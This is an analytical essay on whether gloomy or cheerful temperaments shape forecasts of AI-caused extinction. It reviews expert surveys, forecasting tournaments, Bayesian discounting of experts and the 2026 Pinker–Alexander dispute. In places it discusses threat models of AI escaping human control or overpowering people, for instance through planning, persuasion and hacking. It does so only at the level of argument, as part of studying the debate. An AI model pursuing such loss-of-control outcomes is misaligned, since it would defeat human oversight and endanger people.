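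These numbers are invented, and the real ratio may well be smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares were answering an accusation, and gloomy authors who wanted to be believed might have written the same page. They add in a footnote that they are realists by disposition, not optimists or pessimists, but most optimists and pessimists would also call themselves realists.

In the 1990s Yudkowsky belonged, with Bostrom and Sandberg, to the Extropians, an online community that hoped technology would radically extend human life. According to Ough, Yudkowsky was excited by the possibilities of AI before he was terrified of it. His temperament therefore doesn't easily explain his later forecast, since his earlier one was nearly the opposite.

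A narrow fear can still come from anxiety, though. Some hypochondriacs, for example, are calm about flying. Someone who worries only about AI is less likely to be a general pessimist, but may still have a fixation. Checking whether their worry varies with the evidence from one question to the next would help distinguish a fixation from a conclusion.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, seems to do well on this test. In *Human extinction* (2025), an episode of the *London Futurists* podcast, he said he had concluded from reviewing the scientific literature that killing absolutely everyone is "a really, really high bar". He put the risk from supervolcanoes and from climate change lower than Toby Ord had in *The Precipice*, and the risk from AI perhaps higher. He gave about a one in three chance that it "all goes pear-shaped"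 if somebody builds AGI or something stronger.

His view was mixed even about AI. Some of the technical problems looked easier to him than they had ten years earlier, because language models had learned much about human values from internet text. The politics looked worse. Governments had pushed safety aside at their Paris summit that February, and he did not feel "all that optimistic at this moment", though he added that he might be too close to the subject. He also thought that Ord gave a lower figure for unforeseen dangers because Ord had more faith that humanity would start managing its risks well. So these forecasts do reflect something like optimism or pessimism, at least about institutions, and forecasters sometimes recognize this.

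Sandberg tells the journalists that he sleeps quite well, partly because he thinks he is doing his part to reduce the risk. The deeper reason, he told 80,000 Hours, is that he is "really optimistic", and that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it". For years he has been writing a book on what a civilisation could achieve if it survived. By the time of the interview, the draft was 1,400 pages long, and its topics included designing life for worlds of liquid nitrogen and living off the energy of black holes after the stars have burned out.

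"Optimistic" here means believing that the future could be very good, not that it probably will be. Live Forever Club's *Anders Sandberg*, a summary of a podcast from 2025, gives Sandberg's estimate of the chance of human extinction within a century as 10% and reports that he stresses the other 90%. Many people would call a one in ten chance of extinction a grim forecast, whatever the mood of the person giving it. But Sandberg offers a plausible motive for a cheerful person to study extinction, since someone who expected little from the future would have less reason to devote a career to protecting it.

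### People who are distressed

Not everyone in the field sleeps well. Yoshua Bengio told the BBC in 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bostrom said to Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that it was sad that the dangers he had written about still looked plausible, and he called the present difficulties with controlling AI an "unfortunate vindication". It would have been better, he said, to have been barking up the wrong tree. (In the same interview he confirmed that he used to do stand-up comedy.)

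Bengio and Yudkowsky seem to have become distressed after changing their minds about AI, so their gloom probably came from their forecasts rather than from a lifelong disposition. An outsider who meets them now would have trouble telling which.

Some of the low spirits had nothing to do with extinction and apparently came from the same problems with funding and administrators that upset other university staff. When former staff of the Future of Humanity Institute described to Ough a "slow death" and a "death by a thousand paper cuts", they meant the institute's decline under Oxford's hiring freeze and paperwork. In the summer of 2022, one of them had found the mood "pretty buoyant" because the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was about to put a lot of money into the field, but his business collapsed that autumn.

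Surveys of mental health have found plenty of distress among effective altruists, but they can't show how common it is. In *EA mental health survey: results and analysis*, 303 respondents reported an average of 1.68 mental illnesses each, counting both diagnosed and suspected conditions. The analyst concluded that either effective altruism or the survey itself must attract people with mental disorders, but the data could not show which. A follow-up in 2021 drew 352 responses, and depression and anxiety were again common. Its organisers wanted to hear from people who were struggling, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of effective altruists were.

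The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Positive effects of EA on mental health* relies instead on the movement's 2022 general survey, which was larger and more representative. Most respondents said that their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. However, the Centre exists to promote effective altruism, and people whom the movement had made miserable may have left before the survey. The question was also about what happened after people joined, so most respondents would give the same answer if the movement attracted unusually depressed people and cheered them up a little.

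### Personality tests

Personality tests come closer to measuring temperament. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits, including neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. In 2018 the annual survey of effective altruists included a very short test of all five, in which people rate how well phrases such as "anxious, easily upset" describe them. Nearly 1,200 people took it.

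Men in the effective altruism movement scored lower on neuroticism than the general public, although some people had predicted the opposite. *EA Survey: Personality Traits in the EA Community* suggests that calm people may be more likely to join, or anxious people more likely to leave. It notes that finding out would require testing the same people over several years.

Effective altruists in a later survey were more neurotic than those who had taken the 2018 test. The software company AE Studio ran the survey in spring 2024, giving personality questions to about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. It published the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The questions differed from those in the 2018 test, and the volunteers may have differed too, so it is hard to say whether anything had changed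 in six years.

Neither result is strong evidence about people who study extinction, because effective altruists also work on malaria and factory farming, and in 2018 a smaller share of them worked on AI. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*) questioned roughly 125 alignment researchers about their personalities and views. These researchers are closer to the right group, but the natural comparison would be with other computer scientists of the same age and sex, and nobody seems to have made it. There also doesn't seem to be a good study of whether anxious people give higher estimates of the risk from AI. For now, anyone who claims to know that existential-risk researchers are unusually depressed or unusually cheerful is mostly relying on the ones they have met.

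### AI researchers who are hopeful and worried

There is much better evidence on whether a person has to be gloomy about AI in general to take extinction seriously. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Most of them had chosen to work on building AI, so it would be hard to argue that a morbid interest in extinction drew them to the field.

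Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). Of those who answered, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these net optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and more than half of that 58% were net optimists. Of the net pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

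Each respondent also received one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers were as follows.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Number who answered | Median | Share giving about 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
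| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, but within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These results don't seem to come from panic. ChatGPT, the petition for a pause and the Statement on AI Risk all appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and researchers' forecast for when machines would surpass people at everything moved from 2060 to 2047. But the average probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. Most respondents (55%) also said that concerns about AI rest "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" on misunderstandings of the research.

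### Did the wording produce the worry?

Several researchers think the survey was slanted towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines would surpass people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Others noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism.

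Grace answered that it matters whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts later gave a longer reply in its *FAQ* (2025). The survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment to give people without strong views a reason to respond. About 15% of those invited responded, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few sceptics could have quit partway through.

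Grace's best argument comes from the respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. She looked at them separately, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People who are frightened of AI might be keener to fill in a survey about it, but they would be unlikely to say they had hardly thought about it.

The results also count against some of the objections. Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies to the question about long-run outcomes, but the three questions about extinction don't include it, and their medians were no lower. Seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome, which weakens Mitchell's point about junior researchers.

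Van Erven's complaint that the questions were vague is harder to dismiss. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or disempowerment, but 10% that it would do so because humans lost control of it. The second can't be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers clearly didn't come from careful calculation.

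AI Impacts accepts that the answers are inconsistent and are only rough estimates. It also accepts that many respondents may not have meant literal extinction, since the questions also covered permanent disempowerment and some people wrote in other disasters. Headlines that reported a 5% chance of extinction were therefore overstated.

The format of the answer may matter even more than the wording. One group in Karger and colleagues' study first saw examples of very small risks, including death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, and then had to write the probability of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than usual. Grace replies that this effect has been found only once, and that someone who meant one in a million but felt they had to give a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. The second point seems right about the median respondent, but the experiment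 is worth repeating with AI researchers.

The surveys are decent evidence that many AI researchers who are hopeful overall don't regard the worst case as negligible. They are much weaker evidence that its probability is 5%, and they provide little evidence about the temperament of people whose estimates are far higher.

Such people are easy to find at events about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to a version of the AI Impacts question before the discussion began, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The Harvard audience answered more than two years after the researchers, following a great deal of progress in AI. They had also chosen to come, and people who already think the danger is high will be more likely to attend such an event, or to take a job in AI safety, whatever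 their usual mood.

Differences in knowledge might explain some of the disagreement among experts, but the AI Impacts surveys suggest they can't explain much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In those surveys, however, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of machines smarter than people gave only somewhat higher risk estimates than those who had thought less about them.

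## If a forecaster is gloomy, should the forecast be discounted?

Suppose a proper study found that people who study extinction are gloomier than other academics. Critics would feel vindicated, but it isn't obvious what the finding would imply about extinction.

Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he discovered the ring shape of the benzene molecule in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreaming is an unreliable way to do chemistry, but he was right about the ring. Similarly, an argument about AI might be sound even if someone took it up because they were depressed.

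Anyone who can follow the argument should judge it by its premises and ignore the mood of the person who made it. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, does this for conversations about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It sorts the differences between "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, none of which depends on the speaker's mood.

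Mood could still affect which arguments people come up with. Someone who fears the worst will probably spend longer looking for ways it could happen than for ways it could be avoided. A reader who checks every argument in such a person's book might find no mistakes and still get a one-sided picture. But the remedy is to read the other side as well.

### When listeners cannot check the argument

Most people can't check an argument about how superintelligent AI would behave, so they have to rely on experts. How much weight an expert's warning deserves depends partly on how likely the expert would have been to give it if there were little danger. Similarly, if a doctor sends nearly every patient for a scan, being sent for one is little reason to worry.

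Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of this effect. Suppose a listener starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high, which is odds of 1 to 9. A balanced expert warns of high risk 80% of the time when the risk is high and 20% of the time when it is low. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. After a warning from this expert, the listener multiplies the odds by 4 to get 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

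The table compares this expert with a gloomy one and a cheerful one. The last column is based on the assumption that an expert who doesn't warn of danger says the risk is low.

| Expert | Alarm if risk is high | Alarm if risk is low | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Belief after an alarm | Belief after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| Gloomy | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
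| Cheerful | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% | 6% |

The gloomy expert's warning still raises the listener's belief, but only by about four percentage points. A warning could be reassuring only if the expert gave it more often when the danger was small, and gloom doesn't make people do that. So if a critic showed that Yudkowsky was gloomy by nature, listeners would have reason to give his warning less weight, but not to be less worried than before they heard it.

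Listeners should discount reassurance from cheerful people in the same way. If the cheerful expert says there is little to fear, belief falls only to about 6%, while the same statement from either of the others would lower it to about 3%. If Marc Andreessen is as optimistic by temperament as his manifesto suggests, his P(doom) of zero is weak evidence of safety.

Several weak warnings can also add up. Four gloomy experts who reached their views independently would move belief to about 36%, further than one balanced expert would. But people in AI safety read the same essays, go to the same events and talk to each other constantly, so four of them usually provide much less evidence than four independent experts would.

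These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any expert. To measure them, someone would have to observe the expert's reactions to many dangers whose true size later became clear. But there is some evidence on the related questions of whether people who worry about AI are a skewed sample and whether their disposition drives their estimates.

### Who chooses the work

A field's average estimate can be too high even if everyone in it reasons well. Suppose 900 equally able people study some danger. The evidence is ambiguous, so 300 of them put the risk at 2%, 300 at 10% and 300 at 18%, for an average of 10%. More worried people are more likely to make a career of studying the danger, so 10 of the least worried group do, along with 30 of the middle group and 60 of the most worried. The field then has 100 members whose average estimate is 14%. None of them is biased, but anyone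 who surveys only the field will get too high a figure.

If fretful people are more likely to enter the field and also tend to read ambiguous evidence pessimistically, then the field's average forecast partly reflects their temperament. This is a problem for researchers who admit to being fretful but say that it only explains their choice of subject. The critic is right about that, but it is a reason to adjust the average, not to ignore it.

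It is hard to say how much to adjust the forecast, since people may also join the field because they have read the evidence and found it convincing. Lung specialists presumably take smoking more seriously than most doctors do, but few people would discount their opinion for that reason.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses a similar problem in auctions, the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. A rational bidder knows this and bids a bit less. By the same logic, people who work on extinction risk could lower their estimates of it somewhat, because they might not be in the field if they had read the evidence differently.

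If existential-risk researchers should lower their estimates of the risk because worried people are more likely to enter their field, people who build AI should raise theirs. Those who think a technology is likely to kill everyone mostly don't take jobs building it, though some join AI companies to work on safety, so the builders' average estimate is probably too low. Builders also have money at stake, but the skew would exist even without it.

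Enthusiasm may also affect the builders' forecasts of how fast AI will advance. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. That doesn't show the builders are wrong, because a self-selected group can still be right, and experts and superforecasters who made predictions in 2022 underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

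A broader panel should reduce the skew in estimates of risk. In May and June 2026, the same project asked its experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly. These figures are far below Yudkowsky's, but they are too high to be explained only by an unusually anxious profession.

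### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, has produced most of the evidence on whether forecasters' disposition drives their estimates of extinction risk. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated the dangers from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons. They also exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading others. Ezra Karger's medians for extinction from AI, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, come from this tournament.

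The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Few participants changed their minds.

People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, and this is the result that best supports the critics. These technologies have little in common, so the pattern suggests that something general affects all three estimates. The correlation doesn't show that the cause is gloom, because a belief that governments are bad at handling danger would also raise all three, as would a reluctance to write down very small numbers.

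The institute points out that experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, which seems to count against a general disposition to gloom. This is true of the gaps in percentage points, but the ratios are similar. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters' median, and one reader of the announcement calculated that the nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war (0.55%) was about seven times the superforecasters' (0.074%). Specialists in any danger may tend to give it a high probability, as one would expect if worried people choose the work, or superforecasters may be too reluctant to predict anything unprecedented.

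Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, noticed that people strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried the other participants were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will be able to embarrass them by checking. That may be so, but someone who sincerely believed the usual argument for extinction from AI would also make ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones, because according to that argument things will look fairly normal until AI becomes much more capable than people.

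Nobody gave the participants a personality test. One reader who wanted one predicted that participants worried about AI would score higher on neuroticism, since anxious people may start by assuming that the world is dangerous. The reader also expected them to score higher on openness to unusual ideas, partly because about 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers.

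### What sceptics and worriers disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and gave them eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

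The two sides understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worrier spent 31. Both groups also agreed that there was about a 90% chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100.

The sceptics were only slightly more hopeful than the worried group about the long run, which suggests that temperament was not the main difference between them. They gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. They differed much more on timing. The sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045.

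Superforecasters don't seem especially optimistic about AI in general, either. In the institute's 2026 survey, they gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts gave 62% and the general public 35%.

The institute traces much of the dispute to different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Worriers started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Worriers also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

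One commenter argued that this difference comes from the positions themselves. Someone who expects tomorrow to resemble yesterday can point to history, but someone who expects a break with history has to explain, in several steps, how it will happen. Another commenter accepted this but thought it didn't help the worriers' case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That seems right, and it is a better reason for doubt than the worriers' mood. They can answer it by showing which steps have since proved correct.

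Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the project as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. It had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show what is true of worriers and sceptics in general. The personality findings are also weak. Sceptics answered emails and met deadlines more reliably, which may mean they were more conscientious, or just that they were used to forecasting projects.

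### How the forecasters have scored

Forecasters who predict well deserve more trust than those who predict badly, even if they are gloomier. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers.

Overall, superforecasters and experts did about equally well. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

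Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. These may not have been the same experts who answered the questions about AI, but a gloomy disposition wouldn't explain why they were too optimistic about hydrogen.

The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of existential risk and found almost no correlation. The most accurate quarter of forecasters was about as worried as the least accurate quarter. These results don't support the idea that worried people are worse at forecasting, or that they are better at it. But the record is short, many of the questions were about things that change slowly, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change.

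### Does depression distort judgement?

A critic might say that depression makes people overrate dangers, but a depressed forecaster might answer that it makes them see more clearly, an idea psychologists call depressive realism. The idea comes from a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Yvonne Abramson. As *Moderately more than you wanted to know* describes it, students pressed a button that might or might not affect whether a light came on. Those who weren't depressed tended to overestimate their control, while the depressed students judged theirs fairly well.

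For decades the effect seemed solid. *Illusions of causality*, a 2015 review, said that researchers had replicated it under many conditions, but suggested that passivity might explain it. Someone who presses the button less often has more chances to notice that the light comes on anyway, which takes no special insight. In 2018, *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* found the effect again. When the right answer was zero, less depressed volunteers rated their control at about 15 on average and more depressed volunteers at about 1. The difference was barely statistically significant.

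Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the task in 2022 with 246 people recruited online and 134 students. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, people in the online group who were more depressed overestimated their control, the opposite of the original finding. Among the students, depression made little difference. Depression also had no effect on how well people guessed their own scores on an intelligence test. The researchers had changed some of the measures, and InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* notes that people dispute whether this was a direct replication.

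Other studies have found that depressed people err in the gloomy direction. *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms* reports that depressed patients were about twice as likely as healthy people to rate their own performance as worse than chance. Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, describes a study in which 372 adults estimated the chance that each of 40 everyday events, such as receiving a gift or getting a headache, would happen to them in the next month. Very depressed people underestimated the chance of good events, and the least depressed overestimated it. Depressed people's forecasts of bad events were less accurate, but not consistently too high or too low.

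Everyday events are a long way from extinction, and I know of no study that connects the two. <br>

If the findings do carry over, a depressed forecaster shouldn't claim that sadness makes them wiser, and a critic shouldn't assume that it inflates every estimate of danger. Cheerful forecasters are biased too. According to eLife's *Positive outlooks*, people normally give good news more weight than bad news, and may stop doing so when they feel threatened or depressed.

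### A test for 2028

The charge of gloom also comes from inside the rationalist community. Valentine, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012 and spent years trying to save the world, later admitted using the fear of its end "like an addictive drug". In June 2025 Valentine published *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which suggests that many people who fear AI are expressing an older pain.

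Valentine guesses that some very clever people suffered as infants, before they could form memories or words, and that the distress now affects how they see the whole world. When they meet, they confirm each other's horror. This feels a little like comfort but never relieves the distress, so the alarm has to grow. Valentine compares the result to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever.

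In the essay, Valentine avoids the genetic fallacy by saying that the danger from AI is real and that the trauma theory may be wrong, and by asking only that people check. Valentine proposes that if doom still feels just around the corner in January 2028, as it did in 2025, the community should pause and consider whether emotional work matters more than strategy. Valentine likens this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price, because people find it easier to agree to such a rule in advance.

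Several commenters objected to the date. One said that most people with fairly short timelines expected the critical period to be around 2032 to 2037, so the test would ignore about 80% of predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had thought the timeline was that short when he wrote "AI 2027", but now put even odds on the end of 2028. Another commenter pointed out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence arrives, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it will be.

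Valentine answered that the question was what people should expect to see if distress, and not evidence, were driving the focus on doom, and that the test was never about timelines. The question is a good one, but the proposed observation, continued alarm without catastrophe in January 2028, does little to answer it. Suppose this observation has a 95% chance if the trauma theory is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong, since most forecasts put the danger later. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which would move someone from even odds on the theory to about 54%.

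The condition may not apply, because AI has advanced a great deal in the eighteen months since the essay appeared, and few people would now say the situation feels as it did in June 2025. Valentine never denied that AI was advancing, but when alarm grows while the technology advances, it is hard to tell whether the alarm would have grown anyway.

A more useful test would be how worried people respond to good news. If the trauma theory is right, they should explain it away, but at least some of them don't. Kokotajlo's timeline had lengthened by about a year when he replied to Valentine. Another commenter had expected superintelligence between 2035 and 2045, dropped that forecast by 2018 because AI was progressing too slowly, and returned to it only after seeing the language models that followed GPT-3. Two people who chose to reply are a tiny sample, but anyone could run the same check on the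 many dated forecasts that people in AI safety have published.

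## What did Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argue about in 2026?

Between September and November 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued in public about whether AI might kill everyone, and about whether Pinker had insulted the people who think so. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who has written a dozen books on language, the mind and human progress. Alexander is a psychiatrist who co-wrote "AI 2027" and writes Astral Codex Ten, probably the best-known blog in the rationalist community. Alexander says Pinker attacked people, while Pinker says Alexander has mistaken criticism of an idea for a personal attack.

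### Earlier clashes

In June 2022 Pinker and Alexander joined a long email discussion about whether language models would keep improving as companies made them bigger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who is sceptical of these models, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also took part. Aaronson later wrote that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Aaronson also debated Pinker on his own blog, in a post that Steven Pinker's website (2022) lists under 27 June.

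Pinker was harsher the following year. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of the threat from AI "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and "real AI", among other subjects. He said participants shared "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He described the habit as reasoning abstractly from a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious assumption after another.

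### A challenge, two letters and an essay

The quarrel began in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes the long social media threads and tabloid stories that attacked people who warn about AI after his resignation. Pinker was also posting about AI. On 20 September, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. He offered to debate Pinker anywhere, at any time.

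Pinker declined the challenge six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He objected that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward put-downs, and depend on who is in the audience. In the only one Pinker had done, Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker also thought that if he and Alexander were going to bet money, they should bet on verifiable predictions and not on an audience's vote.

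Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that this was never the purpose. He said he had proposed one because California law forbids him to challenge anyone to a duel. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on a stage, asking "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker used those words as the heading for the first part of a much longer essay, which Quillette published on 23 November.

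### Did Pinker attack people or ideas?

Alexander's complaint on X was that Pinker had mainly said, or boosted other people saying, that:

- people who worry about AI are only scared because they are male;
- nobody can trust them, because they live "unconventional lifestyles";
- their beliefs are insensitive to people who worry about nearer-term harms from AI;
- they are paranoid, and others should laugh them out of the room.

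Pinker answered that he had never criticised Alexander in public, let alone called him paranoid. He apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's integrity. But he stood by his claim that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. He also asked Alexander to agree that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

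The distinction is sound, and it covers "preposterous", since sensible people can believe a preposterous scenario. It helps much less with "paranoid", which describes a state of mind, or with remarks about how people live, which have no bearing on what an AI would do. It also doesn't help Pinker much that he never named Alexander. Alexander had written that Pinker called "us" paranoid, and someone can insult a group without naming its members. Pinker's 2023 aside about "membership" referred to communities in which Alexander is one of the most prominent writers.

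The remark about men is harder to classify. For about a decade Pinker has argued that stories of AI disaster project alpha-male psychology onto machines, and has asked why nobody imagines AI developing along female lines. Alexander may have had this in mind. Pinker's point that intelligence need not come with a wish to dominate is an argument about AI and deserves an answer. The rest is a guess about why the other side gets it wrong, which doesn't make the argument any stronger.

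Pinker doesn't seem to have kept to his own distinction, either. He seems to have treated the question of whether machines can suffer as a matter of character. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, reports that Pinker calls concern for the suffering of AI systems "depraved". Alexander had cited a "pain vector", a pattern of activity inside a model that is associated with pain, and compared sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthetic.

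Alexander's case has weaknesses too. His list doesn't separate what Pinker wrote from what he shared, although sharing a nasty remark is usually less blameworthy than making it. He also has little standing to complain about personal attacks, because he said he would like to watch Pinker squirm. In his defence, he doesn't present his personal criticism of Pinker as an argument about AI, and he says he will deal with the arguments first and then impugn Pinker's honour.

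### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Pinker mainly objects that doomer scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that increases from animals to dull humans, to smart humans, to AI, and finally to a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism good at solving some problems and bad at others, so it makes little sense to ask what happens when there is more intelligence.

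Alexander replies that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He says AI will pass human intelligence at some point. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just before AI reaches the human level.

He also argues that intelligence behaves rather like one quantity. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and in comparisons between primate species. Alexander says the same holds for AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

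Pinker had already answered part of this in his 2022 debate with Aaronson. He compared *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves.

The pattern across AI models is also weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-6 differs from GPT-2 in data, computing power and years of engineering. Any two skills that improved over those years will be correlated, even if they have nothing else in common. Cars, for example, have become faster and safer since 1950, though speed and safety are different things. A better test would compare models of the same age and size.

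But Alexander's case doesn't depend much on *g*. To be dangerous, an AI would only have to be better than people at a handful of things, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and biology. It wouldn't have to be omniscient, and it wouldn't matter whether one mechanism or twenty produced those abilities. Pinker is probably right that intelligence is many things, but to show that AI will be safe, he would have to name an ability that a dangerous AI needs and explain why AI will continue to lack it.

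### Pinker's predictions about language models

Naming such an ability is risky, as Pinker's record shows. Alexander says that at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker has seemed to find it implausible that AI would become any more intelligent.

In the 2022 discussion, Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at very simple arithmetic, such as working out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 came out nine months later and could do these problems easily.

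In February 2023 Pinker told the *Harvard Gazette* that AI at the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander answers with a chart based on work by METR, a group that measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete. METR reported in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years, which is exponential improvement. Alexander also points out that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

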